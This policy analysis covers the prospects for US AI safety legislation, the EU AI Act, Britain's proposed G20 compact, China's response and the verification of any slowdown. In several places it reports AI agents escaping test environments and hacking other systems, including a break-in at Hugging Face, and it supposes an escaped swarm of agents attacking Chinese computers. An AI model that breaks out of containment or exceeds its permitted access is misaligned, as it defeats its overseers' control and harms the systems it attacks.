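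Four Republican senators could plausibly support an AI safety bill. Thune, Cruz and Kennedy have all worked on some form of one, as has Josh Hawley of Missouri, whose bill with the Democrat Richard Blumenthal would have the Energy Department test advanced models. But the four support different bills, and losing even one Democrat would mean finding a fifth Republican.

Overriding a veto is much harder because a quarter of Republican senators would have to defy the president openly. Republicans went against the technology industry's wishes in the Senate's 99 to 1 vote in 2025, but that vote protected states' powers and imposed no new duties on companies. In the House, the few Republicans known for sponsoring these bills, such as Obernolte, Moran and Maloy, fall far short of the 31 needed.

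Bills that the current Congress hasn't passed when it ends on January 3 will lapse. Lieu thinks the Kill Switch Act could pass in the remaining weeks. In October, Guthrie hoped that something would pass before the deadline, but Kennedy already expected a broader AI bill to be impossible.

### Committees, states, China and the veto

Democrats disagree on who should write the law. Senator John Hickenlooper has proposed a select committee on AI, and Senator Chris Van Hollen wanted a joint one with the House. Ron Wyden, who will chair the Finance Committee, asked for details first, and Cruz said that taking the subject away from existing committees "makes no sense", according to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI*. On December 1 Senate Democrats chose Chuck Schumer over Van Hollen as their leader, and Schumer hasn't taken a position. In the House, some incoming committee leaders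 are lobbying against a special panel because they want to protect their authority.

The bills make this rivalry worse because they empower different departments. One relies on Homeland Security, another on Commerce and a third on Energy, while Sanders wants a new agency. Whichever bill passes, the committees that oversee the other departments lose influence.

Pre-emption is a harder problem because it divides the people whose votes a bill needs. Industry wants one national standard. The CCIA estimates that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, mostly from extra tax revenue, though the estimate depends on the CCIA's own assumptions about how fast companies adopt AI. Maria Cantwell, who is in line to chair the Senate Commerce Committee, opposes a comprehensive federal law that would override the states, and 26 attorneys general from both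 parties asked Congress in September to prohibit pre-emption, according to WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms And AI* (2026). Lieu would reject any bill that prevents states from setting stricter standards than the federal ones.

The obvious bargain is for industry to accept strict federal duties in exchange for relief from state ones. The FRONTIER Act began as such a bargain. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports a safety group's complaint that the June draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. With a Democratic majority coming, Trahan no longer needs to offer as much. But her rewrite may lose Obernolte, and with him some of the Republican votes needed to pass the Senate or override a veto.

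A federal floor also requires someone to decide whether a state law is "more protective" than the federal one. If Illinois requires an annual audit of whether a company follows its own plan, and Congress requires a stricter audit every two years, it isn't obvious which law is more protective, and companies would probably take the question to court.

Competition with China affects which limits legislators support more than whether they support any. Johnson and Guthrie cite it as a reason to oppose a moratorium, but Guthrie still supports guardrails. Thune told reporters that Congress could deal with the worst threats without harming the country's ability to stay ahead. A majority of voters told pollsters that safety should come before staying ahead. Legislators who fear losing to China can therefore vote for audits or a kill switch, though that fear gives them a reason to vote against a waiting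 period.

Trump's veto is the largest obstacle to binding regulation. In September he suggested that he wouldn't sign new rules for AI. He softened a little in early November, saying "I don't mind guardrails", provided that they didn't leave the country far behind China (Reuters, *Trump says AI risks can be managed*, 2026). But on November 19 he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation" (Bloomberg, *Trump warns against robust regulations*, 2026). *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* (Londono, 2026), written for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues that the need to get past a veto is a chance to pass light rules.

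That is probably right about the direction. A law that made the accord's four layers compulsory would be the hardest for Trump to veto, because he signed the accord. Congress could also attach a rule to a bill the president needs. Members are already trying to add limits on chip sales to China to the annual defense bill, with support from Johnson and the House Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries. Those limits would hold back Chinese developers but not American ones.

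### Who or what moved Congress

Most of the main bills existed before September 12. Obernolte and Trahan published their first draft in early June. Lieu and Moran introduced theirs two days after OpenAI disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face, and cited it as a reason. The Senate talks began before Amodei's essay and did not advance after it. The clearest result of the companies' September appeal was the nonbinding accord.

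The two House plans came out 16 days after the election, in which a majority of voters called AI and data centers an important factor in their vote. The election also changed who controls the agenda. On November 18, House Democrats made Lieu, who wrote one of these bills, their caucus chair. That is the fourth-highest post in their leadership, so he will now help decide which bills get a vote.

Sponsors mostly cite the industry as a reason for distrust. Jacobs complained that companies write their own rules while their models break out of test environments, and said Americans' safety should never depend on "a company's promise". Elizabeth Warren drew a similar lesson from an espionage scandal around Nvidia's Jensen Huang, according to Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). Neither argument depends on chief executives having asked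 for regulation. Beyer is a partial exception, since he mentioned the "growing chorus of warnings from experts" alongside the recent incidents.

Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which wants audits for all frontier developers, is more optimistic about federal rules than she was a year ago. She credits a more engaged public and the new state laws. Senator Mark Warner, a former technology executive, says Congress never acts until it has a "holy heck moment".

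Industry support has probably had more influence on what the bills contain. Recursive self-improvement was a specialist subject until the companies and their staff began warning about it in public, and both Trahan's rewrite and a policy framework by Cantwell now deal with it. Support from developers also makes it harder for opponents to claim that audits would ruin the industry. But it doesn't answer Trump's main objections, which are that the danger is exaggerated and that he already has the powers he needs. His administration also has the worst relations with the company that asks most insistently for regulation.

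All this happened within about five months, so the causes are impossible to separate cleanly. Amodei's essay may have made AI a bigger issue in the election, and the incidents may have led him to write it. Still, the order of events suggests that the break-in and the election did more than the companies' requests to make a federal law possible.

### What could pass

Disclosure and incident reporting requirements have the best chance of becoming federal law. They appear in nearly every serious proposal, three states already have them, and the largest developers could comply at little extra cost. The dispute over state laws could still keep them from passing.

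Mandatory outside testing is also plausible. Trump and six companies have endorsed independent assessment in principle, and senators of both parties have discussed sending in government auditors. A weak requirement seems more likely than a strong one. For example, Congress might copy Illinois's audits, which don't require the model itself to meet any standard.

Congress could either pass or reject an emergency power to stop a dangerous model. The proposal has sponsors in both parties and a strong advocate in the House leadership, and even Anthropic's cautious draft includes a version. Trump might welcome the power, or he might resent the suggestion that he needs more than he claims to have already. A version that works through the courts would be easier to pass, but slower in an emergency.

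A requirement that government approve every frontier model before release would be harder to pass, because it would delay safe products as well as dangerous ones. A legal limit on the speed of AI development looks unachievable for now. Amodei has proposed a number, but no leading bill contains it, and Lieu and Guthrie both reject the aim of limiting speed.

A capability ceiling, a pause or a ban on superintelligence would need a different president or a much larger shock. A new group called Irreplaceable nonetheless began a seven-figure campaign in early December for a halt to all frontier AI development, modelled on the nuclear freeze movement of the 1980s. Its director, Phil Aroneanu, thinks opposition to any rules will collapse suddenly. WilmerHale expects that a major cyberattack using AI could lead to more sweeping laws. After such an attack, legislators would probably turn to bills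 already written, most of which would stop a rogue model but not slow development of the next one.

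## Europe, Britain, China and the prospects of an international agreement

The European Union's AI Act already places binding rules on American developers' strongest models, because it covers any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever the company is based. The European Commission, the EU's executive arm, proposed the Act in April 2021, and it entered into force in August 2024, two years before the companies made their requests.

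### Europe's law and its first test

Under the Act, a model that took more than 10^25 operations to train normally counts as posing "systemic risk". Its developer must notify the Commission, test the model (including by attacking it), reduce serious risks, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents. Anthropic's June framework used the same computing threshold, but the Act has no revenue threshold, so it can apply to smaller companies. The Act doesn't limit how fast developers may build new models.

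Developers lobbied over the Act while asking for regulation elsewhere. In May 2023, Altman told the US Senate that he supported licences. The same month, he said OpenAI might leave Europe if it couldn't comply with the Act, then took the remark back. Time reported in June that OpenAI had privately argued in 2022 against treating general-purpose systems such as GPT-3 as high-risk. In November 2023, France, Germany and Italy proposed codes of conduct in place of binding duties for these models. France and Germany each had a young AI company to protect, Mistral and Aleph Alpha respectively. Negotiators kept the binding duties in December but applied the heaviest ones only to the largest models.

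A code of practice published in July 2025 spells out the Act's requirements. Signing is voluntary and gives a developer a recognised way to show that it obeys the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral signed. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused, saying that the code created legal uncertainty and went further than the Act. Meta still has to obey the Act, so its refusal did far less damage than refusing to join a purely voluntary accord would have.

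Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their access to the European market and fine their developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models* (2026). Anthropic's maximum fine would be about $1.8 billion based on its estimated 2026 revenue, compared with $1 million per violation in California.

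The Act may soon face its first serious test. The Commission plans to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as early as December, Reuters reported on December 4, citing Bloomberg. Both companies had disclosed that their agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems. Some lawyers think the Act doesn't cover these incidents, because it exempts research and testing done before a model goes on the market. But it also requires developers to address systemic risks that arise from a model's development. The Commission could rely on that clause, though it would be harder to apply to a model the company never released.

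Europe therefore shows that legislators can bind frontier developers without waiting for them to ask for regulation. This was easier in Europe than in the United States because the Commission wanted the law from the start, whereas a bill in Washington has to get past Trump. Most of the companies that bear the heaviest duties are also American, so a European politician who votes for limits puts few local jobs or taxes at risk, unlike Newsom in California.

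It is less clear that the law changes what developers do. OpenAI signed the code a year before its agents broke into Hugging Face. The Commission's strongest power is to keep a model off the European market, which would do little to stop a developer from using that model in California to build the next one.

### Britain's proposal

Britain is relying on persuasion. On November 30, the day Amodei published his second essay on pacing, Prime Minister Andy Burnham told a committee of MPs that AI was near a dangerous tipping point. He cited a letter from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models. The institute believes, though it is "highly uncertain", that AI could advance faster than people's ability to control it. It also wrote that no reliable evidence shows current safety methods will be adequate for much more capable systems, according to The Straits Times'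 *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*.

Burnham hopes G20 leaders will accept an agreement he calls the Manchester Compact at their Manchester summit on November 27 and 28, 2027. Britain will chair the G20, a group of the world's largest economies, that year. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* lists four guardrails. People must be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in. Developers must be open about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts must be able to check how developers manage those risks. AI must serve the public and stay out of the hands of bad actors.

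Burnham has also offered other countries the institute's help in testing models. The institute will publish proposed technical standards before the G20 meets in Miami in December, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*.

Burnham consulted both Amodei and Hassabis two days before he spoke. Hassabis had already endorsed the general idea in January. According to Observer's *Dario Amodei Challenges Jensen Huang’s Vision of Global A.I. Integration* (2026), he told an audience in Davos that cooperation on safety standards between countries such as the United States and China was "vitally needed", and that slowing AI down would take some coordination.

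The guardrails mostly match what the largest developers already accept. They resemble the disclosure and audit laws in California and Illinois, and they don't limit the speed of development. The G20 works by consensus and its declarations aren't enforceable, so Trump could block the compact or sign it and ignore it. *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (WSOC-TV) reports that Washington spends about $10 million a year on its equivalent of the British institute, around an eighth of the British budget. *China and the US will open an "AI communication channel"* (UNN, 2026) reports that in September other world leaders proposed controls on AI that neither the United States nor China joined.

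The timetable is also slow, and Burnham admits that the world can't wait for the Manchester summit. He could do more at home, where he has so far asked companies to be transparent but hasn't required it. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, so a British statute could directly regulate some frontier research, which the EU can't easily do through its power over its market.

### How China has answered

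Beijing's first response to Amodei's September essay was hostile. The foreign ministry called it fearmongering, according to The News International's *China hits back at Anthropic CEO's AI slowdown call* (2026). The commerce ministry called it further proof that the United States was pursuing technological hegemony. Stan (2026) points out in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* that the commerce ministry was treating a chief executive's personal essay as White House policy.

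*Global Times*, a Communist Party newspaper, accused Amodei of wanting to strangle China's AI industry first and negotiate a slowdown afterwards, according to ABC Color's *Medio oficial chino acusa a EE. UU* (2026). After Trump and Johnson rejected a slowdown, the newspaper published *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), which quotes Chinese experts who say that American supporters and opponents of a slowdown both want to contain China and differ only on the surface.

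The complaint has some basis, since the essay asked Washington to keep advanced chips and chipmaking machines from China. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University added that Anthropic competes with Chinese open models. The *Global Times* editorial rejected Amodei's plan but did not deny the danger he described, and it also warned that excluding China would raise the risk of losing control of AI.

By November some official language had moved closer to his. *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* (2026), an essay in the party's theory journal *Qiushi*, warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called it the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. According to ifeng, China's economic planning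 agency said on November 3 that the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems.

*What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* (Leicht and Singer, 2026) had suggested roughly this in September. Leicht and Singer thought the hostile response reflected geopolitics more than a permanent position, and might change once Chinese companies saw catastrophic risks in their own models. But China gives up little by publishing a journal essay. By the standard that applies to American developers, a sacrifice would be better evidence, and China's plans for legislation don't yet include a slowdown.

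The one concrete agreement came out of Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in late September, when the United States and China set up a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for telling each other about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official statements, which are nearly identical except that the American one uses the term "super intelligence". An ninh Thủ đô's *Mỹ - Trung Quốc thiết lập đường dây nóng* reports that neither side had explained what counts as an incident, how the channel would work or which agency would use it. Trump said that he and Xi hadn't spent much time on AI, and had spent most of that time on his new name for it. Xi said that people must always keep AI under control, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026).

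A hotline could still prevent retaliation if an escaped swarm of AI agents attacked Chinese computers and Beijing mistook it for an American attack. But Washington may have little information to share until Congress requires incident reports. OpenAI, for example, had no duty to report its July breach to California.

Some American groups want the dialogue to go further. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, urged the two governments to discuss moderating the speed of AI development. The Institute for Progress recommends that they draft joint guidelines for rapid growth in capabilities and prepare ways to verify them. Trump told reporters after the summit that the United States would not hold back.

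### Would a slowdown just hand China the lead?

Opponents of a slowdown argue that China is close enough behind to take the lead, that it would not slow down in return, and that if it promised to, nobody could check whether it did. This argument applies only to limits that slow development, not to disclosure, audits or an off switch.

Hassabis said in January that Chinese labs were about six months behind, according to The Independent's *AI boss says chip sales to China ‘like selling nuclear weapons’*. A rule that delays every American developer by *d* months would also delay China by *sd* months, where *s* is the share of Chinese progress that depends on American models. If the gap is still six months, the remaining lead would be 6 − *d*(1 − *s*) months. The values of *s* below are only illustrations.

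| Delay to American developers | Lead left if China's progress is independent (*s* = 0) | Lead left if half of it depends on American models (*s* = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| One wait of 90 days: 3 months | 3 months | 4.5 months |
| Lifland's highest estimate for a legal wait: 5 months | 1 month | 3.5 months |
| Häggström's six waits of 60 days: 12 months | China leads by 6 months | Level |
| Six waits of 90 days: 18 months | China leads by 12 months | China leads by 3 months |

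On these figures, the United States could wait once and keep its lead whatever China did, but it would lose that lead over a long series of waits unless Chinese progress depended heavily on American work or something else slowed China down.

Chinese labs appear to depend considerably on American models. Anthropic said in July that Chinese rivals were rapidly closing the gap through unauthorised distillation, which means training a model on a stronger one's answers (Seth, 2026, *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead*). If that is right, a slower American frontier would give them less to copy. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* makes this argument and suggests that the United States could start with domestic rules and extend them abroad later. mtslive, in *America First*, argues that only the United States can build a frontier model, and asks whether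 it could pace AI alone. Hassabis gave this view some support when he said that Chinese labs were very good at catching up but had yet to show that they could innovate beyond the frontier.

A country that keeps up by copying can still take the lead, although it is awkward to claim both that China relies on copying and that it would race ahead with nothing new to copy. *The scramble getting in position to pace the frontier* asks what would happen if a Chinese lab made its own breakthrough or stole the weights of the best American model. Nobody can rule out either, and a government that had just slowed its own companies would take the blame if one happened.

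Whether China would slow down too depends on what its leaders expect to gain by continuing. Suppose they see a 20% chance of overtaking, which they value at 100, and a 10% chance of a disaster, which they value at −100. Racing is then worth 20 − 10 = 10, so they race. Racing would be worth −5, and they would rather stop, if either new evidence raised their estimate of the risk to 25% or chip controls cut their chance of overtaking to 5%.

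The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* describes a more elaborate model from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute. In one of its outcomes, the leader pauses and the follower sprints to catch up. That situation ends when the follower comes to fear catastrophe more, but not when its chip supply is cut. In the simpler calculation above, chip controls can help, but only if they end China's hope of catching up. So far they haven't. China has kept narrowing the gap despite the restrictions, according to NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower*.

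In the model, a bigger prize also gives a stronger reason to cheat, which suggests that talk of a winner-take-all race makes agreement harder. When Trump says that whoever wins AI wins, he is telling Beijing that stopping would mean giving up that prize.

### What inspectors could see

The strongest part of the argument from rivalry is that limits would be hard to verify. Amodei's September essay describes four levels of possible coordination with China, from a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons to a full pause. One of the higher levels is a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, which Amodei compares to the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT), where the United States and the Soviet Union capped their missiles. The New Indian Express objects that satellites could count missiles, but a data center training its own successor looks the same from outside as one answering questions about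 recipes. It adds that the 1963 test ban treaty left out underground nuclear tests because other countries couldn't detect them from a distance.

The severe limits would therefore be the easiest to check. Checking a ceiling on computing power, like the one in MIRI's draft treaty, mostly means finding and watching large collections of chips, which use a lot of electricity. Even then, a speaker presenting the institute's work in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* concedes that it is hard to tell harmless AI activity from dangerous activity. A 60-day wait would restrict developers much less, but to check it, an inspector would have to know what a model is doing inside the company that owns it.

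Embedded evaluators could find that out in principle. Between rival states, this would mean putting American evaluators inside DeepSeek and Chinese evaluators inside Anthropic, while both companies tried to protect their weights from theft. Evaluators from neutral countries might be more acceptable, and Burnham's offer of British expertise could help. Leicht and Singer describe the science of verification as nascent and don't claim to know what is technically possible, so the employee letter's request for international work on verification tools looks sensible. Neither government could now safely rely on the other's promise to slow down.

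### Chips as the price of pacing

American company leaders combine pacing with export controls because they think American developers can slow down only if they have a lead to give up. The controls are meant to slow China while American developers wait. In January, Observer quoted Amodei saying that American companies couldn't slow down because adversaries were building the same technology "at a similar pace". Anthropic argues in a policy paper on 2028 that democracies have a substantial lead in computing power, that export controls helped preserve it, and that Chinese models trail American ones by much less than Chinese chips do.

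There is some evidence that US chip restrictions could slow Chinese AI development. Chinese labs have rented American chips in foreign data centers, and since November 19 a US rule has required licences for much of this trade. Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses this access completely, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026).

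In his November essay, Amodei supports three bills that would track Nvidia chips sold abroad, tighten limits on chipmaking equipment and ban sales of Nvidia's more advanced Blackwell chips to China for 18 months. OpenAI supports them too, according to The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*. Export controls also help the companies commercially, because cheap Chinese models compete with their own. That doesn't make the security argument wrong, but a company's support for controls that benefit it is little evidence of whether it would accept limits on itself.

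In Washington, it helps to request the waiting period and the controls together. A legislator who fears losing to China can then support the waiting period without appearing to give up the race, and members of both parties already favour the controls. The risk is that Congress will pass the controls, perhaps in the annual defense bill, without the waiting period.

Supporting limits on AI while trying to widen the American lead is a serious handicap abroad. Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator quoted by Stan, complains that Amodei admits pacing would need China's cooperation while openly seeking to widen that lead. Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argue that China will never accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place. They want the United States to threaten to throttle China's progress to get a deal that binds both sides.

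This would require a concession that Amodei hasn't offered. A threat works as leverage only if the other side can avoid it by agreeing. In November Amodei wrote that the United States should seek coordination with China while "holding the line on export controls". If the controls stay in place whatever China does, Beijing gains much less by slowing down. The Baruch Plan had a similar imbalance, but the Montreal Protocol bound rival producers alike.

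Amodei could reply that lifting the controls early would be reckless, since China might take the chips and break the agreement. That objection is reasonable while verification is so poor. The United States could address it by relaxing the controls in stages, as each side proved it was complying. But members of Congress who support pacing because it comes with chip controls would be hard to persuade.

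China also has leverage, since it supplies many of the components in American data centers and could restrict exports of rare earths, metals used in advanced weapons and electronics. CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma* describes the worry that strict controls push other countries to develop competing technology that might eventually surpass America's. To build up its own industry, Beijing has already discouraged purchases of Nvidia's H200 chips, which Trump was willing to sell.

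The tone of Amodei's request for export controls may matter separately from its content. Mowshowitz, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, supports the controls but doubts that aggressively adversarial language leads anywhere good. Amodei could keep asking for the controls and drop some of that language. Doing so would do him little harm in Beijing, though it might lose him some votes for the controls in Washington.

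For now, the two governments can most easily agree on steps that need little inspection and don't require either to give up a lead. They could define an incident, name the agencies that will answer the hotline, and agree not to use AI to develop biological weapons, the lowest of Amodei's four levels. A joint limit on the speed of AI development would need verification tools that don't exist yet and a president willing to slow American companies down.
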